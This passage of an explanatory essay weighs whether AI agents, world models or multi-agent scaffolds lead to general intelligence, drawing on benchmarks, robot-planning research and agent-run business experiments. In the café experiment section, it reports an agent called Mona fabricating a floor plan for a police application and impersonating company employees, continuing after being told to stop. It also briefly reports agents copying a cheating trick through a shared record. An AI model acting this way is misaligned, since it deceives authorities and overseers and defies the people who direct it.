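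Neither run could have lasted for days if most errors had been fatal. Most ideas in this kind of research fail, and the system has to recognize the failures and try something else. Nearly every definition of general intelligence includes this ability to revise a plan, and the two runs are good evidence that current systems have it, at least in mathematics and cryptography.

In both fields, a reliable check can catch errors that the system misses. Both problems were also clearly stated before the run began, whereas choosing a promising problem can be a large part of a researcher's job. A researcher also helped with the HAWK run.

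OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of work inside the company. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

### Untidy work

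METR acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when someone judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

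OpenAI's internal figures support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Success varies this much even among technical jobs at one company, so an average horizon can hide large differences between tasks.

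Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. He cites an estimate, based on other benchmarks, that the best model at the start of September would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

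Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to apply METR's numbers to ordinary work, though the exact ratios are uncertain. The 26.7 hours is well beyond what METR's older tasks could measure. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfill. If one request in five is impossible as stated, no agent can reach 80% at any length. METR's human times, by contrast, come mainly from people who succeeded. Still, a constant failure rate that gave 46% success on tasks of two to four hours would put the 80% horizon between 35 and 70 minutes. If the real figure is 12 minutes, agents are also failing at many short tasks, which is a different problem from failing because a task is long.

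Wiblin's review, recorded in July 2026, covers experiments that give agents something closer to a whole job. The first is Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. A year earlier, models had ended with about $1,000. By July they were making about $10,000, but the simulation's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The best strategy, oddly, involves talking suppliers into providing stock almost for free, and some newer models earned less because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically. According to Wiblin, the models' main weakness was that they never stopped to work out how to win the game.

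The AI Village gives models real-world projects, such as raising money or organizing an event. Over one to two years, the models raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise and attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Early models lost track of what they were doing and needed people to step in. Later ones kept track better but spent too much time planning and too little acting.

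Andon Labs, an AI testing company, went further and put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Mona, the agent that runs the café, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put seats outside. The application included a floor plan Mona had made up. Mona also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol license, and after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. It ordered 120 eggs for a café that can't cook eggs, and it sometimes missed the deadline for ordering the day's food. In two months, the café sold about $10,400 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

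Luna, the agent in charge of the shop, handled daily operations reasonably well but did almost no long-term planning. It ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the spares on sale. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

The losses are hard to interpret because most new cafés fail under human owners too, and no person ran a similar business alongside for comparison. The agents' behavior is more informative. Both kept a business open for months, which a system that stopped working after its first error couldn't have done. Their worst decisions were poor judgments on short tasks, not slips in a long chain of steps. One agent, for example, ordered 120 eggs without considering whether the café had any use for them.

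Models have improved considerably since July, so these results probably understate what current agents can do. In Wiblin's review, results on office work depend heavily on how much of the job the test includes. On GDPval, a set of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, AI graders compared models' work with that of experienced people and preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of work with thousands of disorganized files and conflicting demands, the same model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. That standard is severe, since one missed requirement counts as failure, but the result is an example of the *p*ⁿ problem in ordinary office work.

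In its November update, METR tested judgment more directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is especially long. Wiblin says one of the handful of most important questions for predicting AI's effects on society is whether agents are improving faster on clean or messy work. The question is hard to answer because the two kinds of work are so different that nobody has found a common scale for them.

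### Whether long work has to involve acting

A system can also work through a long problem without acting. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a flat pattern can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin says the model did this through ordinary written reasoning, with no mathematical software or other tools. It listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture and tried them, dropping each one that reached a dead end, until one worked. The model was a question-answering system in the sense used here, but it persisted and changed course much as an agent would.

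It could do so because everything it needed was in the question or in its training. But someone running a café has to find out whether the bread has arrived, and someone debugging a program has to see what happens after each fix. A person could pass these facts to a question-answering system and carry out its instructions, but a job of 1,000 actions, at a minute each, would take that person nearly 17 hours. This is a good commercial reason to build agents, but it doesn't affect whether the system giving the instructions is intelligent.

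A question-answering system has more difficulty with work that nobody has asked for yet. A café manager has to remember that the food order is due, but a system that waits for questions can't bring it up. A person or a simple timer could prompt the system every hour to check what needs doing, although a system that keeps receiving that prompt and directing the response is effectively an agent. The timer wouldn't solve the whole problem either, since Mona could act at any hour and still missed some of its deadlines.

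## Predicting the results of actions

A simple prediction of what would happen next would have stopped Mona from ordering the eggs. Such predictions require a world model, an internal model of how a situation will change, including in response to one's own actions. Yann LeCun argues that a system without a world model can't be a proper agent. He also thinks language models lack one, so he concludes that agents built on them are not the route to general intelligence.

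### Planning with a world model

A system that plans with a world model repeats these steps:

1. It encodes the situation, turning what it observes into a list of numbers called a representation, *z*₀. It encodes the goal in the same way, often from a picture of the finished job, to get *g*.
2. It proposes a sequence of *m* actions, *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on.
3. It predicts the results. The world model *F* takes a representation and an action and computes the next representation, *z*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The system applies *F* once for each action.
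4. It compares the last prediction with the goal, usually by the squared distance ‖*z*ₘ − *g*‖². It then adjusts the actions to reduce the distance and predicts again.
5. It carries out the first action, or the first few, of the best sequence it has found.
6. It observes what actually happened and plans again from there.

Suppose a boat has two minutes to reach a jetty 6 meters upstream. Its world model predicts that each minute the engine will move it forward by the chosen setting, up to 6 meters, and the current will carry it back 1 meter. Settings of 2 and 2 would take it 2 meters, 6 and 6 would take it 10, and 4 and 4 would take it 6, so it starts with a setting of 4. But the current is really 2 meters a minute, so after one minute the boat has gone 2 meters instead of 3. If it keeps to its plan, it will end up 2 meters short. If it plans again with the same world model, it will choose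 5 and end up 1 meter short. If it also corrects its estimate of the current, it will choose 6 and reach the jetty.

A language model can choose an action without predicting and comparing results. It receives the goal and the record so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, and repeats this until it has written a complete action. On the boat, it might write "4" because boats in similar stories used that setting, which would be right whenever the current was normal. The model may also write out a prediction while it reasons, such as "if I change this function, refunds may break", and then choose something else. But the usual loop doesn't require this, whereas a planner has to predict an action's result before choosing it.

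### LeCun's argument

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun's position paper, starts with the question of how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. A car that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to learn that taking a bend too fast makes it skid. The teenager already knows enough about moving objects to predict the skid, and so avoids most fatal mistakes. LeCun suggests that this kind of knowledge, called common sense, is a collection of world models.

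He proposed a design with six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and an actor proposes actions. The world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores how bad each predicted result would be. A short-term memory stores this information, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. Part of the cost module is fixed and contains the system's basic drives, which might include curiosity or keeping its battery charged.

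The design also has a fast mode. In LeCun's slides from an April 2022 talk, a policy module picks an action directly from the current state. VentureBeat traces the two modes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. LeCun therefore accepts some actions chosen without planning, but objects to systems that can't plan when they need to.

At Davos in January 2026, Yann LeCun said he could not imagine building agentic systems that were unable to predict the consequences of their actions, according to Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). In April he told an audience at Brown University that almost none of today's agentic systems can make such predictions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as calling action without prediction "a very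 bad way to produce an action" and possibly a dangerous one.

By then he had left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, partly because the company had decided to work only on language models. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build world models, mainly from video, and it has raised more than $1 billion. At Brown he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

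LeCun's argument makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is a general claim about acting, that good agents must foresee consequences. The second is about particular systems, that language models can't foresee them, and the strong version of it is hard to accept. According to The Decoder, LeCun said in a debate that language models cannot truly plan, but the way OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture looks a lot like planning.

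Agents can also work with less prediction than LeCun's argument suggests. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, meaning that a machine can look at what is happening instead of predicting it. The agent that repaired the sales report did this when it ran the tests instead of predicting what its change would break. Acting and then checking the result works well for software, where an agent can usually undo a mistake, but badly for medical treatment or driving, where LeCun's argument is much stronger.

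### Text and a child's eyes

LeCun also argues that text doesn't contain enough information about the world. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, he said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports his view that language models are "completely useless" on signals such as video and industrial sensor readings.

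His comparison is usually between about 100 terabytes of training text and what a four-year-old has seen. The figure for the child is a rough estimate. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, by the age of four. Each optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each fiber carries one byte a second, the two eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, or about 115 terabytes over the four years.

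So the two amounts are about equal, and the claim that the child has seen more depends on the rate per fiber. The child would be far ahead at 10 bytes a second and far behind at a tenth of a byte. Still, four years of looking around might supply as much raw data as a body of text that would take more than a thousand lifetimes to read.

But the amount of data is a poor measure of how much a learner can get from it. A child who stares at a wall for an hour takes in 7 gigabytes by this estimate and learns almost nothing. A physics textbook takes up a few megabytes and contains the results of centuries of experiments. Children who are blind from birth receive no visual data and still develop general intelligence. The comparison gives good reason to expect that video contains much that text leaves out, especially about how objects move. It doesn't show that a learner can't form a world model from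 text, and developers can also train language models on images and video.

It also has little to do with acting. LeCun wants machines to learn as much as they can by observation, because trying things in the real world is expensive and dangerous. He notes that infants learn much of their basic physics before they can do much. Sutton judges today's agents the same way, though his view of learning is nearly the opposite.

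Some of the data most useful to a planner is scarce because it must record what people did as well as what the camera saw. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes startups that pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. The head of Odyssey, a world-model company, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019.

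### H-JEPA

LeCun's research program uses a method called Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts the next representation instead of the next image, so it doesn't have to predict every leaf and shadow correctly. This makes planning much faster. The review *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds to plan each robot action, while a system that generates images of the future takes about four minutes.

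Long plans are harder because each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors build up, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five possible actions at each step, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps. If the system could split the job into five parts of four steps each, it would have only 625 sequences to consider per part, or 3,125 in all, plus the work of choosing where each part should end.

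LeCun's 2022 paper proposed a hierarchy of world models for this reason. In April 2026, a team that included him reported encouraging results from an early version in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). Their system raised a real robot arm's success rate at picking up and placing objects from 0% to 70% when the only instruction was a picture of the goal. All the levels of that system shared one representation. In October, several of the same researchers, some now at AMI Labs, published *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), in which each level learns its own.

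The hardest test of H-JEPA was a maze in a simulator. A four-legged robot with eight motors had to walk to a place about 80 time steps away, shown to it only as an image. H-JEPA's lowest level predicts five time steps ahead, the second ten and the third 20. The robot's legs swing back and forth quickly, so their position is hard to predict 20 steps ahead. The third level learns to leave out the legs and keep the robot's place in the maze, which changes slowly.

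Planning starts at the top:

1. The third level looks for a route of up to five predictions, or 100 time steps, that ends at the goal. It works with "macro-actions", each of which summarizes 20 time steps of motor commands in four numbers.
2. The first state it predicts along the route becomes a subgoal for the second level, which plans how to get there.
3. The first state that the second level predicts becomes a subgoal for the lowest level, which works out commands for the motors.
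4. The robot carries out ten time steps of commands, looks around, and plans again from the top.

To hand a subgoal down, the system has to compare states at different levels of detail. It takes the lower level's predicted state, encodes it as the upper level would, and measures the distance to the subgoal there:

‖*E*(*z*_lower) − *z*_subgoal‖²

where *E* is the upper level's encoder. The lower level can therefore reach the subgoal with the legs in any position, as long as the robot is in the right place.

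A single-level planner has to plan just as far ahead in much smaller steps. In this test it planned 23 predictions ahead and had to choose 920 numbers (115 time steps for eight motors), while the third level of H-JEPA had to choose at most 20.

The table gives success rates for different numbers of levels in each of the four simulated tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
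| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking through a maze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Moving a dot between four rooms | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Picking up and placing a cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

More levels help up to a point. Zhang and colleagues think the block task went wrong because its recordings are short. An upper level must be trained on long recordings, and the four-level model could use only 14% as many training clips as the single-level model.

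Two further tests suggest that the gain in the maze depended on both the subgoals and the simpler representation. When the team planned on a single level but measured the distance to the goal in the third level's representation, the robot succeeded only 22% of the time. When they planned on three levels that all shared one representation, its success rate was a little over half the full system's 73%.

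The team also tried recordings of real robots in many different rooms. At first the model learned to encode the room and ignored the moving arm, because the room stays the same and is easy to predict. Performance was zero until the team added a training objective that made the model infer which action had led from one state to the next. A system that learns by watching evidently needs some way to tell what matters for acting. Even then, the team only compared the model's plans with recordings of human operators' actions, and the next step is to run the plans on a physical robot.

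These results are good evidence that predicting at several timescales helps with long plans, but weak evidence about the route to general intelligence, because the tasks are far smaller than those language-model agents already do. Planning is also slow, because H-JEPA tries between 25 and 800 sequences at each level and adjusts them up to 90 times. To save time, the follow-up *WARP-JEPA* (November 2026) uses a network that proposes plans in one pass and a world model that selects the best of them, which is a step toward a system that writes its next action directly.

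### General agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, supports the first half of LeCun's argument. It proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change, that the agent can see everything relevant, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't act at random. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or choices between such sequences. Its probability of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible. If the best possible agent would succeed 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the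 time.

Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then work out an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.10 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.01 when *n* is 5,001. An agent that can handle very long sequences of subgoals must therefore contain an accurate model, even if it often fails.

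The proof offers the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes, and a robot can meet its goal either by pressing a blue button and then having the door open *at most* *k* times in 100 pushes, or by pressing a red button and then having it open *more than* *k* times. When *k* is 10, a good agent presses red, because the door will almost certainly open more than ten times. When *k* is 50, it presses blue. The best possible agent switches at 30, so an observer who raises *k* and watches for the switch can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time. A less reliable agent may switch early or late, which is why the error depends on δ. The same method works for every action in every state, and the inferred probabilities together make up a world model.

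The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals concern only the next step. A robot that has to open a door right now with one of two handles needs to identify which handle is more likely to work, but not how likely either one is. Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to learn anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

They also tested the method on simple agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the environment's rules with a small average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

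An agent may contain a world model without using it to plan, since the theorem's proof shows only that the agent's choices contain the information. The theorem also allows large relative errors for rare events. If an accident follows an action once in 1,000 times, then with *n* = 51 and δ = 0.2 the error can be as large as 0.007, seven times the true probability. An agent could meet the standard while treating the accident as impossible, even if the accident is as serious as the loss of someone's only copy of a file.

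The assumption that the agent sees everything is unrealistic for most work, and language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to both cases and showed that somewhat less capable agents also contain world models.

The theorem counts against the hope of reaching general intelligence with agents that never learn how the world works. Richens and colleagues see it as a reason to build explicit world models, and give LeCun's 2022 design as one example. But the theorem applies to agents of any design, so it also weakens his case against language-model agents. If such an agent can reliably achieve many different long-term goals in some environment, it already contains a model of that environment. To keep his conclusion, LeCun has to argue that these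 agents are not that capable, or that their world models are too poor outside a few areas. The theorem is also no reason to think that everything with a world model must act.

### Whether language-model agents already have world models

The older experiments had mixed results. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose its moves. In a later study, researchers trained models on driving directions in New York until the models predicted the turns almost perfectly. But the map implied by the models' internal workings was full of impossible routes.

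The theorem helps explain how both results can be true. A model can give good directions for ordinary trips without having learned every street, because its task doesn't require the rest. A driver who had to take detours, avoid tolls or visit five places in a set order would need a better map. Richens and colleagues also cite work from 2025 as evidence that agents trained without any explicit model may learn to plan.

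More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, where the best language models of late 2026 finish unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. The most direct test is the Schema scaffold, in which the language model writes its theory of a game as a program that predicts what each move will do, which is a world model in LeCun's sense. These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't predict the results of their actions at all.

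Evidence from games doesn't show that agents can predict the results of their actions in general. Each game has a fixed goal, whereas the theorem requires success at many different goals in the same environment. An agent might learn just enough about a game to win it. A stricter test would give an agent one environment and a long list of new goals. Since Richens and colleagues' method needs only the agent's choices, researchers could use it on commercial agents without access to their weights.

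Mona's egg order suggests a different weakness. A current language model would almost certainly say no if asked whether a café with no way to cook eggs should order 120 of them. If so, Mona had the information it needed to predict the problem but didn't use it before placing the order. LeCun's design addresses this directly, because the system has to predict the result of every plan it considers. A developer could get part of the benefit more easily by having a language model write down, before each important action, what it expects to happen, though its predictions might still be poor about situations that text describes badly.

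The two approaches can also be combined. *ThinkJEPA* uses a reasoning model trained on images and text to guide a JEPA, which predicts fine movements well but tracks events poorly over longer periods. If such combinations turn out to work best, LeCun will have been right that agents need better world models, but those models could supplement language models rather than replace them.

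## Whether the software around a model is the route or a temporary aid

A scaffold can run several models and send each request to the one that handles it best, or it can give copies of the same model different jobs and pass work between them. In *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems are the way to AGI. They contrast these systems, which they call "agentic AI", with a monolithic model, meaning one network trained on every task. This is perhaps the fullest academic case that the software around a model is the route to general intelligence. It relies on derivations, without experiments, so its conclusions depend heavily on its assumptions.

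### From one model to a graph of specialists

The argument assumes that the world's work divides into *K* kinds of task, each with its own rule for getting from an input to the right answer. Within each kind, the inputs vary in only a few ways. A photograph of a clock has millions of pixels, but if only the hands move, two numbers describe the changes. Let *D* be the number of dimensions needed to describe all the inputs together, and *d* the much smaller number needed for one kind of task.

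A monolithic model must find one group of settings, θ, that works for every task. A specialist in task *k* can use the best settings for that task alone, θₖ*. If αₖ is the share of work that belongs to task *k*, and Lₖ is the loss (a measure of error) on it, the monolithic model's average loss is roughly

Σ αₖ × Lₖ(θₖ*) + Σ (αₖ/2) × ‖θ − θₖ*‖²,

where the distance counts for more on tasks whose loss rises steeply. The first sum is the loss that a team of specialists would have. The second is the cost of compromise, which is above zero whenever the specialists' best settings differ. Liao and colleagues call this the Average Trap.

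Suppose a tea machine has one setting, the brewing time. Green tea needs 2 minutes and herbal tea needs 6, customers order them equally often, and the loss is the square of the error in minutes. The best single setting is 4 minutes, with a loss of 4 on every cup, while a separate machine for each tea would have no loss. If errors on herbal tea count three times as much, the best single setting moves to 5 minutes.

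The next step adds a router, which looks at each input and passes it to one specialist. Liao and colleagues estimate that, with *N* training examples, the monolithic model's error is about N^(−1/D) and the routed system's is about K × N^(−1/d). Suppose the inputs have six dimensions (D), divided among three tasks (K) with two dimensions each (d), and ignore the constants. The monolithic model then needs a million examples to reach an error of 0.1, while the routed system needs 900.

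A router also makes mistakes, and it has more ways to go wrong when there are more specialists to choose from. For a neural-network router trained on *M* examples, the paper's estimate of this error is (1 − 1/√K) × √(K/M). As printed, the formula gives a single model the lowest total of the two errors, because K × N^(−1/d) rises with *K* if *d* stays fixed. The total can be lowest with more than one specialist only if dividing the work more finely also makes each specialist's task simpler. The table assumes that it does, with 6/*K* dimensions for each specialist, a million training examples for the specialists and 2,500 for the router.

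| Specialists | Their own error | Error from routing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 6 | Almost 0 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

Agents usually pass work to one another, so the last step replaces the router with a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of boxes and arrows in which following the arrows never leads back to the same box. Each box is an agent that works on the output of the agents before it. The job succeeds only if every agent succeeds, so their probabilities of success multiply, as they did for the steps of a long task.

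Errors can also grow as agents pass work along. If an agent's output is wrong by 0.01 and each of the next two agents doubles the error, it reaches 0.04. A checker that removes nine-tenths of the error would cut it to 0.004. Liao and colleagues therefore advise designers to put critics after long chains and to use voting or verification before critical decisions. They conclude that if a graph of agents limits this growth, its error falls faster than a monolithic model's as data or model size increases. They blame the frequent failures of today's agent teams on badly designed graphs.

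### Whether one model could learn the same division of labor

The tea machine did badly because it had no input indicating which tea it was making. Given a label *x*, which is 0 for green tea and 1 for herbal, it can brew for 2 + 4*x* minutes and get both right. This machine stores two numbers, as many as the two specialists did together.

A large language model is in the same position, because a request usually shows what kind of task it is. One set of weights can produce French for a translation and Python for a programming problem. The Average Trap arises only if no single set of weights is best for every task. But the comparison of training examples assumes models large enough to fit all their training data, and a network that large can itself contain the router and the specialists. The trap may still matter for a network too small for all its tasks.

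The calculations also favor the specialists, which are given the few dimensions that matter, while the monolithic model gets no information about the structure and must cover the whole space. By the paper's own assumptions, real data is like a set of examples that each lie on one of three threads strung across a room. A simple program that copies the answer of the nearest known example needs only enough examples to cover the threads, not the whole room, and nobody has to tell it which thread is which.

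Tasks also overlap, since grammar and arithmetic help with thousands of jobs. An appendix to the paper allows for this with a number γ, the share of each task's dimensions that all tasks have in common, and concludes that the specialists keep an advantage at any overlap short of 100%. Its own formula for the ratio of data needed,

K^d × ε^((1 − γ)(D − d)),

gives a different answer for the three tasks above, where the target error ε is 0.1. With no overlap, the specialists need 0.09% as much data as the single model. With half the dimensions in common they need 9%, and with 80% in common they need 1.4 times *as much* as the single model. The advantage is certain only as the target error approaches zero.

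Liao and colleagues answer the related objection that large models already contain specialists. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router inside the network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. They accept that this is the same principle and count its success as support for their theory, but reply that agents go further because agents have separate parameters, reason over many steps and use tools. However, if a router inside one network can avoid the Average Trap, the trap is not a reason to put the router in a scaffold.

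Many teams of agents don't have separate parameters. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agents can share one underlying model and differ only in their roles or objectives. Every member of such a team inherits whatever compromises training has built into that model.

The theorem also doesn't establish that the software around a model is the route to general intelligence, because a graph of specialists need not act on anything. Three text classifiers in a row would meet the formal definition of agentic AI without taking an action or observing a result. At most, the theorem shows that dividing labor helps, but not whether the division should be inside a model or around it.

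### What teams of agents have done

According to the blog Noahpinion, many people nevertheless credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The claim appears in the blog's introduction to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), which it republished in October.

Some mathematical work suits a team very well, such as putting a proof that already exists on paper into a form that a computer can check. Agents can divide the argument into smaller statements and work on them separately. Once a statement is precise, one agent can use it before another has proved it, and the proof checker will reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. This can save a lot of time. If 40 agents finish such a job in ten days, they do 400 agent-days of work, and a single agent would need more than 13 months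 to do all of it.

The success of a swarm of agents doesn't show that the swarm was necessary. To find out how much the teamwork contributed, researchers have to give a single agent the same problem and the same resources.

### Teams compared with single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) made that comparison under controlled conditions. The researchers tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

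- In an independent team, the agents worked without communicating.
- In a centralized team, a coordinator directed the others.
- In a decentralized team, the agents communicated with one another directly.
- A hybrid team combined the last two arrangements.

Every design had the same tools, prompts and computing budget, so a team couldn't win simply by using more of everything.

Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that teams of agents did much better than a single agent on work they could do in parallel, but could do worse on work with a strict order. According to *from agents to systems the real future*, a summary on Substack, a centralized team improved on the single agent by about 80% in financial analysis, and a decentralized one by about 9% in web navigation. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse at sequential planning. These are relative changes,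 so if a single agent scored 40% on each task, the centralized team would score about 72% in financial analysis, and teams would score between 12% and 24% in planning.

A fixed budget explains some of the losses. Agents spend tokens on messages to one another, and each sees only part of what the others have learned. Mistakes also spread. According to the same summary, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of about 17, while a coordinator held this to about 4.4, which fits what Liao and colleagues say about checkers. Adding more agents usually hurt once a single agent got about 45% of a task set right. This result matters most for the future of scaffolds, because better models cross that threshold on more and more tasks.

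The order of the work also limits how fast a team can go. If a job contains *W* hours of work and its longest chain of dependent steps takes *C* hours, then *n* agents need at least the larger of *W*/*n* and *C* hours. For a job with 120 hours of work and a 30-hour chain, the minimum is 30 hours with four agents, and a fifth can't lower it. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates teams on randomly generated graphs of dependent steps and measures both coverage, which is the share of steps finished, and the best score, which is the highest value among the finished steps. Converting a known proof into computer-checked form needs coverage, because one missing lemma leaves the proof incomplete. The best score matters more in a search for a new idea, which needs one very good result and may not benefit from a thousand mediocre steps.

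In software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, total and per-agent token use rose as coordination took up more of the work. These figures measure token use, so a larger team could still be worthwhile if someone needed the program sooner.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports Toby Ord's estimate that a team of four agents needs about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Because the four work at the same time and each uses half as many tokens as the single agent would, the job can take half as long. Multiplying the number of agents by ten improved performance about as much as giving one agent three to five times the tokens. By the same rule, 1,000 agents would perform about as well as one agent with 27 to 125 times the tokens.

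Naam is more sceptical. He argues that adding agents helps with speed but much less with intelligence, by which he means solving harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, gains in intelligence often diminish very quickly and may stop altogether, whereas theoretical models of AI progress assume far larger benefits from running many copies. He also points out that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

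Ord's estimate and Naam's argument are more compatible than they may seem. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 5 points each time one agent's tokens double. If four agents are worth one agent with twice the tokens, doubling the number of agents adds only 2.5 points. Going from one agent to 1,000 would add about 25 points, and going from 1,000 to a million would add another 25 at a thousand times the cost. The score would keep rising as agents were added, but each additional point would cost far more than the last.

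The comparison of tokens with experiments is weaker evidence, because researchers use tokens for much besides experiments and the number of experiments depends on the computing power available. Naam says that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change. Noahpinion's introduction also questions how much the argument matters while the underlying models are improving steadily. That seems right for the route claim, which doesn't depend on teams of agents. If a single agent keeps improving, it could still lead to general intelligence even if a million agents are hardly better than a thousand.

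Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay from the DeepMind Institute, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents with abilities beyond those of any single model. They point out that the major transitions in the history of life, such as the one from single cells to multicellular bodies, were highly social. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), a reply to a similar essay, argues that groups can also be collectively stupid. This happened in Vaid's experiments, where cheating spread through a shared record as agents copied a teammate's trick because it had worked.

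The history of life also shows that a group becomes more capable than its members only once they specialize and depend on one another, as cells in a body do. Agents in most teams are copies of one model with different instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) expects teams built from elaborate prompts to give way to models that developers have trained to cooperate, which would put the skill of cooperating in the weights.

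### Goals and identity that come from outside

The machine learning researcher Eric Xing and his co-authors object to today's agents on different grounds. In *Critique of Agent Model* (Xing, Deng and Hou, 2026), they argue that a system has genuine agency only if certain structures are part of the system itself. They call today's products "agentic" because their competence lies in workflows that engineers built around a model. They call a system "agentive" if its abilities arise from within, and they think only such a system could operate with real autonomy in the open world.

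They analyze agents along five dimensions. The table compares a typical current agent with their proposed design, the Goal-Identity-Configurator.

| Dimension | Typical agent today | Proposed design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A person writes it, and the scaffold shows it to the model at each step | The system divides broad goals into smaller ones at several levels |
| Identity | A file or standing instruction describes the agent's role | The system's identity develops over time |
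| Decision-making | The model writes its next action | The system simulates the results of actions with a separately trained world model |
| Self-regulation | The scaffold enforces limits and prompts the model to check its work | A learned module, the configurator, regulates the system |
| Learning | The weights stay fixed, and notes go into files | The system directs its own learning from real and simulated experience |

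LeCun's 2022 design also had a configurator and a separate world model. Its approach to learning goes further than most current proposals. Downes (2026), quoting the paper, reports that the agent would update its parameters from what happens in deployment and also train on imaginary episodes generated by its world model. Imaginary practice takes few resources, but if the world model is wrong, the agent will learn the wrong behavior.

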